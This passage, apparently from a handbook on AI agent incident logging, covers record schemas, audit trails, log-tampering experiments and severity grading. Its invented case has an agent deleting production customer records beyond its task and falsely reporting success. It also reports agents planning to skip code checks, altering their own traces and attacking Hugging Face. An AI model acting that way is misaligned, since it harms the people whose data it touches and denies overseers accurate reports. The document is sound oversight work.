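| `autonomy.intended` | Fixed list | By closing | How independently should it have worked? |
| `autonomy.effective` | Fixed list | By closing | How independently did it work? |

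Each entry has four separate version fields because any of the four parts can change while the others stay the same. Ezell and colleagues recount that in May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company traced this to a change in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. If the entry had recorded only the model's version, investigators would have looked in the wrong place.

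The account matters because an agent may work with the permissions of the person who gave it the task or under its own account, and anyone who has to disable that account quickly needs its name. *Incident Record and Postmortem Linkage Schema*, a page from an online handbook for teams that run agents, lists as a common failure an incident record that shows the damage but leaves the account behind it unclear. The handbook's accompanying software does not yet store a full incident record, so the page describes a design rather than experience.

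Operators often treat what an agent may do and what it can do as the same thing. In the invented case the credential allowed more than the task did, and the agent used the difference. Comparing the three lists gives a first idea of where to look:

- If the agent stayed within its task and still did harm, the task itself was probably the problem.
- If it went beyond its task but not beyond what the systems allowed, somebody had given it too much access.
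- If it went beyond what the systems should have allowed, then the agent or an attacker got past a control.

Kumar and colleagues list four workable levels of autonomy. An assistant responds to a user and has no continuing task. An approval-gated copilot needs a person's confirmation before a consequential action. A semi-autonomous agent takes several consequential steps without asking, but within a task that a user gave it. A fully autonomous agent runs continuously and decides when to act. They place a coding agent on the platform Replit, which reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025, at the third level, and a bot that posted on social media without anyone checking its messages at the fourth. They base the level on what the system did in the incident, not on the maximum autonomy advertised for the product. An internal log can also record the level the operator intended, since the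 operator knows it.

### Fields for what happened

| Field | Type | Required | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| `summary` | Text | At opening | What did people or instruments observe? |
| `actions` | List: time, tool, action, target, count, effect, reversibility, request identifier, evidence | By closing | What did the agent do, and what changed? |
| `agent_claims` | List: time, claim, result of check | By closing | What did the agent say about it? |
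| `inferences` | List: statement, confidence, basis | Optional | What does the author think happened, and why? |
| `memory_changes` | List | By closing | Did the agent store anything that later runs will read? |
| `agents_contacted` | List | By closing | Which other agents did it exchange messages with? |
| `affected.systems` | List | At opening | What did the incident damage or expose? |
| `affected.people` | List: group, number, time of notification | By closing | Who suffered, and do they know? |
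| `severity.realised`, `severity.potential` | Fixed scale | By closing | How bad was it, and how bad could it have been? |
| `failure_patterns` | Fixed list | By closing | In what way did the agent or its surroundings fail? |
| `containment` | List: action, time, person | At opening | What has anyone done to stop it? |
| `evidence` | List: identifier, kind, location, hash, time of copying | By closing | Where is the proof, and is it still the same? |

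Each entry should describe the agent's actions in terms a reader can understand. Pustozerova and colleagues give the example of an agent that uses web pages. A record that it clicked the "approve" button can go straight into a report, but a record that it clicked a certain region of the screen is little use. Similarly, "deleted customer records" is better than the raw database command, which stays in the evidence.

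The request identifier solves a narrower problem that the handbook describes. Suppose an agent requests a support ticket, gets no reply and asks again. If both requests carry the same identifier, a reviewer can tell whether there are two real tickets or just one whose reply was lost. If the request were for a payment, a duplicate would cost someone money.

Each piece of evidence has a hash because it is stored outside the log, where someone could edit it. The hash does not preserve the file, so whoever opens the entry should also exempt the original from scheduled deletion.

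An engineer opening an entry during an emergency has only six questions to answer: why the entry exists, when somebody noticed the problem, who noticed, what they saw, which system it concerns, and what anyone has done about it. Limiting this work matters because, as Pustozerova and colleagues warn, an administrative burden can itself lead to further failures. Software can supply the identifiers and the recording time. If the engineer knows which run of the agent was responsible, software can also copy the versions, tools, account and task from the activity records.

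### Observation, inference and the agent's own account

A colleague with a different theory of what happened should still be able to accept an observation, such as "The account deleted 1,240 records from production at 14:02." "The agent confused the two databases" is an inference, even if it turns out to be correct.

Readers find it hard to set aside an initial explanation once it is part of the description. Sidhu and colleagues' template therefore includes the instruction "Describe observable system behaviour. Avoid causal explanations", and has a separate section for suspected causes. The European Commission's form includes the question "What went wrong with the system?", which invites reporters to mix observations with causes. Guesses are still worth recording, because an engineer's hunch at 16:52 may save hours. In the schema, a hunch goes under `inferences` with its basis and a level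 of confidence. Later analysis of causes goes there too.

Pustozerova and colleagues note that an incident involving people and agents may not have one agreed version of events. When two witnesses disagree, each should write a log event under their own identifier, and nobody should merge their accounts into a compromise that neither accepts.

The agent's explanation needs its own field because it is evidence only of what the agent said, unlike an observation of the event or a colleague's considered view. It can still be very informative. Ezell and colleagues describe a test in which an OpenAI agent, in its written reasoning, openly planned to cheat by skipping the checks on its code. But they also cite research showing that written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer, and that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour.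 An agent asked afterwards why it did something may just produce a plausible story.

In the invented case, the agent reported at 14:09 that the clean-up had succeeded. If the engineer had copied that message into the summary, a manager might have taken it as the company's finding. Under `agent_claims`, the same message is evidence that the agent's report was unreliable. Each claim is marked "unchecked", "supported" or "contradicted".

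### Unknown, not applicable and none

A blank under "containment" could mean that nobody has done anything, that the author doesn't know whether anybody has, or that the author skipped the question. A manager would react differently to each. The schema therefore forbids blanks and reserves three values:

- `unknown`: the question has an answer, but the author does not have it
- `none`: somebody has checked, and the answer is that there is nothing
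- `not_applicable`: the question makes no sense for this incident

Kumar and colleagues similarly record "unknown" when a source does not mention a safeguard, rather than conclude that the operator had none. They also mark 36 records as outside the scope of one of their classifications, so that nobody thinks a reviewer forgot to classify them.

The rule complicates the software slightly, because a number field may now contain a word, which the software has to handle before it adds anything up. Whoever fills in the entry may also be tempted to choose "not applicable" too quickly. OpenAI's agents improvised their own message board, so the absence of an official channel does not prove that an agent worked alone. `agents_contacted` should be "unknown" until somebody has read the activity records.

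### Fixed lists and free text

Fixed lists make it possible to count similar incidents. If one engineer writes "wiped the DB" and another writes "unintended record removal", a search for either phrase will miss the other. Fixed lists also protect privacy. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend that standardised reports avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough that each contains a reasonable number of incidents, because a rare combination of categories can identify a company or person.

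But lists of categories become outdated and lose detail. Sidhu and colleagues observe that a classification by technology written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Their own template has the same weakness. None of its eight intended uses, which range from facial recognition to autonomous vehicles, fits an agent that cleans up databases. Broad categories can also hide details an engineer needs. Ezell and colleagues mention two accidents with the same self-driving vehicle, one caused by unexpected braking and the other by a misread stop sign, which a coarse classification would treat as the same kind of event.

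For an internal log, the best compromise is to write the description first, choose the category afterwards, and keep both. Kumar and colleagues sorted detailed descriptions of how incidents began into eight families and kept the original wording. 113 of the 487 records still ended up in "other", but because the wording was kept, someone can reread them and add a better category. In the schema, the summary, claims and inferences are free text, while status, autonomy, severity and failure patterns come from lists. Customer names should stay out of the free text because they are difficult to remove from an append-only log.

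### The first log event at 16:52

JSON is a plain-text format for named fields that both people and software can read. The example below is the engineer's first log event in the invented case, and its names, identifiers and hashes are also invented. Since 16:40 the engineer has looked at the production database's log and the beginning and end of the agent's activity record, but has not read the middle of that record.

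```json
{
  "schema_version": "1.0",
  "incident_id": "INC-2026-0007",
  "event_number": 1,
  "event_type": "opened",
  "status": "open",
  "reason_opened": "actual_harm",
  "related_incidents": "unknown",
  "author": "staff-0233",
  "occurred_at": { "time": "2026-03-03T14:02:00Z", "certainty": "known" },
  "detected_at": { "time": "2026-03-03T16:40:00Z", "certainty": "known" },
  "detected_by": "staff",
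  "recorded_at": "2026-03-03T16:52:00Z",
  "agent": {
    "id": "db-cleanup-agent",
    "version": "2.3.1",
    "model": "example-model",
    "model_version": "unknown",
    "prompt_version": "cleanup-prompt-7",
    "tools": [
      { "name": "sql-client", "version": "5.1" },
      { "name": "git", "version": "2.47.1" }
    ],
    "acted_as": "svc-cleanup"
  },
  "task": {
    "instruction": "Remove the test records from the staging database.",
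    "delegation_chain": ["staff-0417", "db-cleanup-agent"]
  },
  "authority": {
    "granted": ["delete test records in staging"],
    "available": "unknown",
    "used": ["delete customer records in production"],
    "boundaries_crossed": ["staging to production"]
  },
  "autonomy": {
    "intended": "semi_autonomous",
    "effective": "unknown"
  },
  "summary": "Customer records are missing from production. The database log shows that svc-cleanup deleted 1,240 records at 14:02 UTC.",
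  "actions": [
    {
      "time": "2026-03-03T14:02:00Z",
      "tool": "sql-client",
      "action": "delete",
      "target": "production customer records",
      "count": 1240,
      "effect": "records no longer in the database",
      "reversible": "unknown",
      "request_id": "tx-904417",
      "evidence": ["E1"]
    }
  ],
  "agent_claims": [
    {
      "time": "2026-03-03T14:09:00Z",
      "claim": "Clean-up completed successfully.",
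      "check": "unchecked",
      "evidence": ["E2"]
    }
  ],
  "inferences": [
    {
      "statement": "The agent ran its staging clean-up against production.",
      "confidence": "medium",
      "basis": "The account and the time match. Full activity record not yet read."
    }
  ],
  "memory_changes": "not_applicable",
  "agents_contacted": "unknown",
  "affected": {
    "systems": ["production customer database"],
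    "people": [
      { "group": "customers", "number": "unknown", "notified_at": "none" }
    ]
  },
  "severity": { "realised": "unknown", "potential": "unknown" },
  "failure_patterns": "unknown",
  "containment": "none",
  "evidence": [
    {
      "id": "E1",
      "kind": "database log extract",
      "location": "evidence/INC-2026-0007/db-log.txt",
      "sha256": "9f2c41d76b08e35a14c7f9b2d05e8a637731bc4e2f96d018a5e40c7b63d8129f",
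      "copied_at": "2026-03-03T16:47:00Z"
    },
    {
      "id": "E2",
      "kind": "agent activity record",
      "location": "evidence/INC-2026-0007/run-88213.json",
      "sha256": "3be7905cd14fa28658c09e1d7ab36f42e60d71c894b25fa30c8e63d7b1f4592a",
      "copied_at": "2026-03-03T16:50:00Z"
    }
  ]
}
```

Ten fields are still "unknown", and different people can fill them in. The team that runs the agent can look up the exact model version. The middle of the activity record should show whether a person approved the deletion, which determines the effective autonomy, and whether the agent exchanged messages with other agents. Whoever manages credentials can find out what else `svc-cleanup` can access. The deletion proves that it can access production, but it may also have access to the payroll system. The number of customers is unknown and can't be worked out from the known number of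 records, because one customer may have several.

The deletion may be reversible, depending on the backups, which nobody has examined yet. The two severity grades depend partly on whether it is. Somebody also needs to search the log for earlier incidents of the same kind and choose the failure patterns. Later log events will record these answers without changing the first event.

"Not applicable" appears once, because this agent keeps no memory between runs. "None" appears twice, because nobody has told the customers or contained the incident. Telling the customers can wait until the company knows what to tell them. But `svc-cleanup` can still delete records in production, so the first person to read the entry should disable the account before another agent uses it.

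## The activity records behind an entry

The engineer can answer the open questions from the agent's activity record only if software recorded the necessary details at the time. Rerunning the agent would not help, because the model may act differently the second time and the database has changed since.

Many organisations find out too late that they don't have the records they expected. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue describes clients who took three days to look for their logs, then said they couldn't find them or had never stored them. She is talking about employees who use AI tools without permission, but an agent's records disappear in the same way. Systems start overwriting old logs immediately, and firewall records of connections to AI services are often gone before investigators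 arrive.

Six kinds of record about an agent have to exist before anyone discovers an incident. In this table, the harness is the software that runs the agent and passes messages between the model and its tools.

| Record | Who or what should write it | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| The task, the standing instructions and everything the agent read | The harness | Whether the agent misread its task or obeyed planted text |
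| Every tool call, with its arguments | A gateway between the agent and its tools | What the agent tried to do, including attempts that failed |
| The effect of each action | The system that the agent acted on, such as a database or mail server | What actually changed |
| Permission checks and approvals | The system that grants permission | Whether anybody allowed the action beforehand |
| Versions of the agent, model and tools | The harness | Which build to repair |
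| The time of each action | Every writer, from synchronised clocks | What came first |

Often the harness writes all six, and then there is nothing to check its account against.

### The Agent Audit Trail draft

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for such records. It is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. This draft is an individual submission from a company called CyberSecAI. Its second version, numbered 01, is dated 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027. It has no standing as a standard, and in a notice on the first page the IETF asks people to cite drafts only as "work in progress". It is still worth reading as a checklist because it covers questions that many home-made formats ignore.

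Every record has twelve mandatory fields. The right-hand column shows what they might hold for the deletion in the invented case.

| Field | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `record_id` | Unique identifier of the record | A random identifier |
| `timestamp` | When the event occurred | 14:02 UTC on 3 March 2026 |
| `agent_id` | Which agent acted | `urn:agent:db-cleanup-agent` |
| `agent_version` | Which build of the agent | 2.3.1 |
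| `session_id` | Which run the record belongs to | A random identifier |
| `action_type` | One of seven types: tool call, tool response, decision, delegation, escalation, error, lifecycle event | `tool_call` |
| `action_detail` | Details that depend on the type | Tool `sql-client`, and a hash of the command |
| `outcome` | Success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated | `success` |
| `trust_level` | How well others can verify the agent's identity, from L0 (not at all) to L4 | `L1` |
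| `parent_record_id` | The record before this one | A random identifier |
| `prev_hash` | Hash of the record before this one | 64 characters |
| `record_phase` | Whether software wrote the record before, during or after the action | `post_execution` |

This record shows only that the agent used its database tool at 14:02 and that the tool worked. It doesn't show which database the agent used, what it deleted or how many rows it deleted. Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs in the records to protect privacy, so the command appears only as a hash. An investigator can use the hash to check a guess at the command but can't recover the command from it. Sharif therefore tells operators who need the raw data to store it in a separate system and link it by `record_id`, and that system is essential for incident work. The draft makes the model's name optional. It has a field for the type of credential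 but none for the account, so an operator would have to add one to fill in `agent.acted_as`.

### Records written before and after an action

Sharif added `record_phase` in the second version because a log written entirely after the event could meet all the first version's requirements without showing that any check had ever stopped an action. The second version requires a decision to refuse an action, or to refer it to a person, to be recorded before the action could have run. It also requires systems that are high-risk under the EU AI Act to keep two records for every action that changes something outside the agent, such as a database write, a message or a payment. The record written beforehand holds the authorisation decision, and the one written afterwards holds the result and should refer back to the first.

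In the invented case, a record from just before the deletion would be more useful than one from just after. It might show that the company's policy allowed `svc-cleanup` to delete anything anywhere, in which case the policy would need fixing. If there was no such record, either nothing checked the command or the check left no trace. A record written before an action also survives if the agent crashes partway through, so the engineer at least knows what may have started.

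In this format, the outcome "success" means that the action had permission to proceed if the record was written beforehand, and that the action finished if it was written afterwards. Anyone who counts successes without looking at the phase will count many actions twice. The phase label can also be wrong. Sharif calls it a violation to mark a record as "pre-execution" when it was written later, but detecting this requires a second clock, such as a timestamp from an outside service, which the draft makes optional.

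Another field, `recording_component`, names the software that wrote the record. It is mandatory whenever that software was not the agent itself, and if it is missing, readers must assume that the agent wrote the record. This default is sensible because an operator who forgets the field makes the evidence look weaker than it is. Agents at the two lowest trust levels may write their own records. From L2 upwards, a separate component, such as a gateway that all the agent's traffic passes through, should write the records and sign them with its own key.

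When one company runs both the agent and the gateway, the company can still tamper with the record, even though the agent can't. The draft's claim that an independent recorder has no incentive to omit or alter anything is too optimistic in that case.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions

Many teams already use OpenTelemetry, whereas few will adopt an individual draft. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives monitoring tools a shared vocabulary. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start and an end, and linked spans form a trace. Its *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* cover model calls, agent operations, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to tools.

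These conventions are changing quickly. Greptime (2026), a database company, reports that version 1.38 added details of tool definitions and tool calls, 1.39 added MCP, and 1.41 added spans for whole workflows and made the tool's name a required part of each tool span. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved the conventions into their own repository in June 2026, still marked "Development", and that the repository had no official release as of 21 August. An operator should store the version of the conventions with each trace, or a search for last year's field names may find nothing.

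OpenTelemetry exists to help engineers find slow or broken operations, and three of its usual settings are bad for evidence:

- Software normally sends a span when the operation ends, so a crash can lose it, and nothing shows that a permission check came first.
- Recording of prompts and answers is usually off unless somebody turns it on.
- Many teams keep only a random sample of traces to save money. At a sampling rate of 10%, there would be a 90% chance that the run that deleted the customer records was not in the store at all.

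The conventions also leave tamper protection to whoever stores the data. An operator that already has OpenTelemetry should probably still keep it, but turn off sampling for every agent that can alter or send anything and copy the traces to a store the agent cannot write to.

### Why an intact log can be incomplete

A log can be incomplete even with better fields and stronger protection against tampering. For example, if hashes protect the clean-up agent's record, an auditor still can't use them to find out whether the agent deleted anything else that afternoon.

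1. A hash check compares the stored records with a fingerprint of those same records.
2. An action that the harness never recorded is missing from both, so it can't cause a mismatch.
3. If the agent made two deletions and the harness recorded both, the auditor sees two records and a valid check. If the agent made three and the harness recorded two, the auditor sees exactly the same thing.
4. No test of that log alone can tell the two afternoons apart, however good the cryptography.
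5. A second record can tell them apart, provided that the third deletion had to leave a mark in it and that whoever keeps the first log cannot change it.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) develops this reasoning into a proof and a procedure. An auditor can check a claim, such as "a person approves every external email", only if the operator first specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records needed and who writes each of them, and the rule for deciding the verdict. The claim is "contradicted" if the records show one genuine violation. It is "supported" if the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope and that each one complied. Otherwise it is "undecidable", and the auditor names the missing record.

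In Zhao's worked example, a firm's agent emails documents to outsiders. The firm's policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the attachment before the agent sends an email. Three systems keep separate records: the agent logs what it sent, an authorisation server logs the permissions that people granted, and a mail gateway logs what left the firm.

| Email | Agent's log | Authorisation server | Mail gateway | Finding |
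|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tx-19` | Sent, with a reference to a permission | A user approved that recipient and attachment beforehand | Delivered, with a matching attachment | Complied with the policy |
| `tx-23` | Sent, after a user clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window | No permission in a complete log | Delivered | Violated the policy |
| `tx-31` | Sent, with no reference to a permission | The firm lost the log for that hour | Not needed for the finding | Undecidable |
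| A fourth email | No entry, although the log's signatures and hashes are valid | No matching permission | Delivered from the agent's account | Undecidable |

`tx-23` alone contradicts the firm's claim for the whole month. The click in the chat window doesn't change this, because the agent's own interface recorded the click and nothing tied it to a permission for that recipient and attachment. A tamper-evident log would not have revealed the fourth email, which was found only because the gateway counted four emails and the agent's log had three. That email remains undecidable because a person might have used the same account.

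The comparison also depends on details that formats often omit. Zhao cites another Internet-Draft, on identity for AI agents, which an IETF working group has taken up. That draft's seven minimum audit fields include the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. Records with only those fields would not have been enough to settle any of the four cases.

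Zhao made up the example for teaching and did not run an agent, and nobody has yet tested whether the method helps auditors reach better verdicts. The proof also simplifies by assuming that an operator may leave actions out of its log but never invents any, although software can do both.

In the invented case, the claim might be "On 3 March the clean-up agent deleted nothing in production except these 1,240 records". No one can confirm or refute this claim from the agent's activity record alone. The production database keeps its own log, which the agent does not write. If that log is complete for the day and contains no other deletion by `svc-cleanup`, it supports the claim. If it contains another deletion by that account, the company must find out whether any other program uses the account before it blames the agent.

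### An experiment with 28 false records

As evidence that this matters in practice, Zhao cites *Hearsay*, a preprint by Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in which a hash chain over a harness's own log flagged none of 28 injected faults and a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. In a hash chain, each record contains the hash of the one before. The researchers added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent that people really use, and altered aider to write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain was valid every time, as it should have been, because nobody had changed the records after aider wrote them.

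The outside log recorded activity at two points that a harness cannot avoid. One part recorded every message to and from the model, and the other recorded every process started and every file changed. Dai and colleagues then compared this log with the harness's own record. They classed anything missing from the harness's record as an omission, and anything that appeared only in that record as an invention or an alteration.

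Dai and colleagues acknowledge that finding all 28 was easy because they knew in advance which records were false. In a harder test, with a model from a third company and all the comparison rules fixed before the runs, the method found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 untouched records. In an earlier harder test, it found 109 of 115 alterations, but under the rules fixed beforehand it also flagged 37 of 115 untouched records. Most of those false alarms had one cause, which the researchers then exempted. An operator that builds something similar should expect a similar period of tuning.

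Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second one. When Dai and colleagues showed the altered and untouched records to AI models, one model caught 49% of the alterations and wrongly suspected 5% of the untouched records. Another caught 85% but wrongly suspected 42%. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, caught 37% and wrongly suspected 10%.

The experiment also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several at once, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model again, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 had lost replies, for this or one other reason. Each record looked complete, but an investigator who wanted to know what the model had tried to do would have missed those attempts. Dai and colleagues compared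 365 unaltered records in all and found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

They also had an AI model examine the code of 16 agent frameworks and required it to quote the relevant lines. It found no framework that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep an append-only log, but the same software writes it, and the other thirteen keep no such log. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16.

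The tasks in these experiments lasted at most seven minutes, and the outside log misses some information. For the last tool output of a run, it records only the exit code, which indicates whether a program finished normally. In the invented case, the database tool would have finished normally whether it deleted test records or customers' records. The outside log would have shown that the tool ran, but only the production database could show what it deleted. The second record therefore has to come from the system the agent can damage.

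Wijk and colleagues found that agents under test had altered parts of their own traces, which is another reason not to let an agent keep the only record of its actions.

### What the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to work with

An outside investigator depends on the records the operator hands over. Wijk and colleagues could ask OpenAI for transcripts but had no direct access to the infrastructure that held them. They began with about 80, and OpenAI added about 200 more during the first visit. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the second visit, the investigators warned that they might be missing important events, and OpenAI checked and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that used the message board and supplied the 1,196 transcripts it found. Some were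 already in the earlier set, so the total came to about 1,300.

The investigators checked how complete this larger set was with the same kind of comparison as Zhao's auditor. They picked 100 messages at random from the message board, which was a separate record of what the agents had done, and looked for the transcript behind each one. They found the exact action for 93 messages and probably the right agent for another six, and concluded that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of the activity on the board. The test did not cover actions that left no message there, but an estimate with a known method is still much more useful than an operator's assurance that it has handed over everything.

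The transcripts also had only approximate start and end times, with none for individual actions, and OpenAI said that it couldn't reconstruct those in the time available. The investigators estimated them from points where the time appeared in something an agent read, such as a web server's reply. When they tested this method on known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Recording the time of every action takes very little extra work if the software does it when the action happens.

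Hugging Face didn't know at first whose agents had attacked it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company analysed more than 17,000 recorded events. The company's later replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), counts 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July, in about 6,280 clusters. These are the actions that the company was "able to recover", according to a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), so the true number may be higher. They came from logs in a code sandbox, a rented computing environment that the agents had used as a base. Without those logs, Hugging Face would have had to rely much more on the traces in its own systems.

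Most of the actions failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). A log of only the successful actions would have omitted most of what happened, including what the agents were looking for.

No team can read that many actions by hand in a day. Hugging Face used AI models and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked the attack commands because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to an openly available model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. It advises others to choose and test such a model before they need one.

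### How long to keep the records

Three provisions of the EU AI Act deal with keeping logs, and all three apply only to high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) places the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Other laws, especially data protection law, can change the period. The duties start with the rest of the high-risk rules, in December 2027 at the earliest.

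Sharif's draft is unreliable on this point. It gives the starting date as August 2026, which the EU had already postponed when the draft appeared, and wrongly attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12. Its recommendation to keep high-risk records for 12 months, to allow for slow audits and investigations, is still reasonable.

Article 12 doesn't specify which fields an ordinary operator should record. Standards should eventually fill that gap. Zhao reports that ISO/IEC 24970, on logging by AI systems, has reached its final draft and that a European standard, prEN 18229-1, is awaiting approval.

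The company in the invented case probably has no duty under these articles, so it would have to choose how long to keep its activity records. Past delays in discovering incidents are a good guide. Anthropic took 72 days to detect the false tip that its model sent to the Philadelphia police, and Services Australia heard about the access to its files after 84 days. A company that deletes activity records after 30 days would have lost the relevant ones in both cases, while keeping them for six months would have preserved them.

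Protecting and searching the records usually costs more than storing them. If the company's 500 daily tasks produce 5 megabytes of records each, that adds up to 2.5 gigabytes a day and under 500 gigabytes in six months, which fits on one ordinary disk. In the experiments by Dai and colleagues, the outside log needed at least 1.08 times as much space as the records it checked, and 2.78 times as much as they stored it. Storage costs grow for agents that run for days, and some transcripts from the Hugging Face attack were many millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word).

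The conflict with privacy is harder to resolve. A full activity record of a clean-up task may contain every customer record the agent looked at, and an office assistant's record may contain its users' private email. The General Data Protection Regulation bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it, and the possibility that an incident might come to light later can't justify keeping everything indefinitely. Six months of complete records would also attract thieves. Sharif's solution, keeping only hashes, protects people well but leaves investigators little to read. The protection is also imperfect, because anyone can hash a list of likely names and look for matches. The draft itself treats some hashed records as personal data.

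A reasonable compromise is to separate the outline of each run from its content. The outline holds times, versions, accounts, tools, targets, counts, outcomes and hashes. It contains little personal data, and the company can keep it for a year or more. The content holds prompts, arguments, web pages and replies. Few people should have access to it, and software should remove passwords and tokens before storing it. The company can delete the content after six months, or sooner for agents that can only read public material. The company should record its reasons for each retention period. Wityak says of security decisions in general that a company can defend a choice it reasoned through at the time much better than one it can't explain.

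Once an entry is open, the exemption from scheduled deletion should cover every record that might bear on the incident, including records on systems the agent's team does not run. In the invented case, the company might keep the agent's transcript for six months while the production database overwrites its log every week. The engineer copied an extract from that log at 16:47, but it contains only what seemed relevant at the time. If `svc-cleanup` deleted anything else that day, the evidence is in the rest of the log, which will be gone by 10 March unless someone saves it.

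## Grading severity

The engineer left both severity grades "unknown" in the first log event. Managers need those grades to decide which entries to read first and to compare quarters. That only works if everyone who grades incidents agrees on what a grade measures.

### Severity, urgency, likelihood and blame

Severity is how bad the outcome of an incident was, or could have been. People confuse it with urgency, likelihood and blame.

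Urgency is how soon somebody has to act. At 16:52 the clean-up agent's account could still delete production records, so the incident was very urgent. Disabling the account would remove most of the urgency but would not restore any records. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in its criteria for deciding which AI incidents need international attention. It treats the speed at which harm spreads as relevant to urgency but not as a separate reason to escalate.

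Likelihood is the probability that the same thing will happen again. It matters when a company decides what to fix, but a single incident reveals little about it, because nobody can estimate a rate without knowing how many tasks went well. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that public incident databases likewise can't measure risk, because they don't record how widely people use the systems involved.

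The grade should not assign blame. If a high grade implies that a colleague did something wrong, staff will argue grades down and doubt the promise not to punish people for opening entries. Gomez and colleagues also leave intent out of their criteria. People can rarely establish it in the first hours, and the decision to escalate doesn't depend on it. They cite the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to report certain outbreaks whether the cause was natural or deliberate.

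### Realised and potential severity

Realised severity is how bad the outcome was, and potential severity is how bad it could plausibly have been. If the production database had rejected the agent's credential, the realised severity would have been "none", but the potential severity would have included the loss of 1,240 customer records.

Realised and potential severity can be far apart, as in one of the ten cases on which Gomez and colleagues tried out their criteria. Security researchers got into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. On a five-level scale, the realised severity was 2 or 3, but it could have been 4 or 5 if criminals had got there first. With only one severity field, whoever keeps the log would have to either exaggerate what happened or hide the danger.

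Potential severity is harder to grade because it depends on what the grader imagines could have happened. With enough bad luck, almost any incident could have ruined the company. The grading procedure below therefore limits how much of the incident a grader may change when imagining a worse outcome.

### Scales that grade the harm

A five-level harm scale comes from Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what others wrote. The 272 experts estimated how much harm each of 24 AI risks would do over five years. The researchers adapted the scale from existing frameworks, and they say that reaching expert consensus on the scale itself would take a separate study. It covers ten kinds of harm. Four are physical (injury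 and death, and damage to infrastructure, property or the environment), one is financial, and the other five concern malicious content, unequal treatment, rights, democracy and privacy. These are its thresholds for physical and financial harm:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
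| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Minor and negligible | Less than "substantial" | Less than $1 million |

Saeri and colleagues raised their threshold for "catastrophic" losses after learning, in a pilot with six experts, that some AI risks might already cost more than $10 billion a year. The change left a gap below the new threshold, so a loss of $50 billion has no severity level. The researchers also warn that the same level may not mean the same thing for different kinds of harm. For example, permanent authoritarian rule counts as catastrophic, but it may be closer in gravity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

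The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates the same ten kinds of harm in events that have already happened. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) describes the tracker's June 2026 export of 1,498 incidents. Each kind of harm has three ratings from 0 to 5, for direct harm, indirect harm, and harm that the rater inferred from the description, so each incident has 30 ratings. Distinguishing direct from indirect harm is useful because it would separate the deleted records in the invented case from the payments that did not go out. But 30 ratings are far too many for an engineer to fill in, and most would probably be the same. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents are rated 1, and only 10 are rated 5.

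These scales are hard for a company to use, mainly because they cover harm to whole societies. If an agent destroyed customer data worth $900,000, it might be the worst incident in the history of a firm with 50 employees, but it would be minor at most on the financial thresholds of Saeri and colleagues. Nearly every entry in such a firm's log would get one of the two lowest grades, so managers couldn't use the grades to decide what to read first.

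Abraham and colleagues looked at 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2014 and 2025, of which 33 were rated "negligible", 39 "minor", 3 "substantial" and none "severe". The researchers had no field for crash severity and used one for impact on national security, so the low ratings don't show that the incidents were mild. Fatal crashes, including a Tesla crash in 2016 and an Uber crash in 2018, were not rated severe. Both ranked below a set of allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driving software, which was one of the three "substantial" incidents.

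The 96% figure mainly shows what happens when people grade incidents on a scale meant for something else. Abraham and colleagues recommend established crash scales such as KABCO, which runs from property damage to death. A company should likewise base its levels on the harm its own agents can do.

### A scale that grades the action

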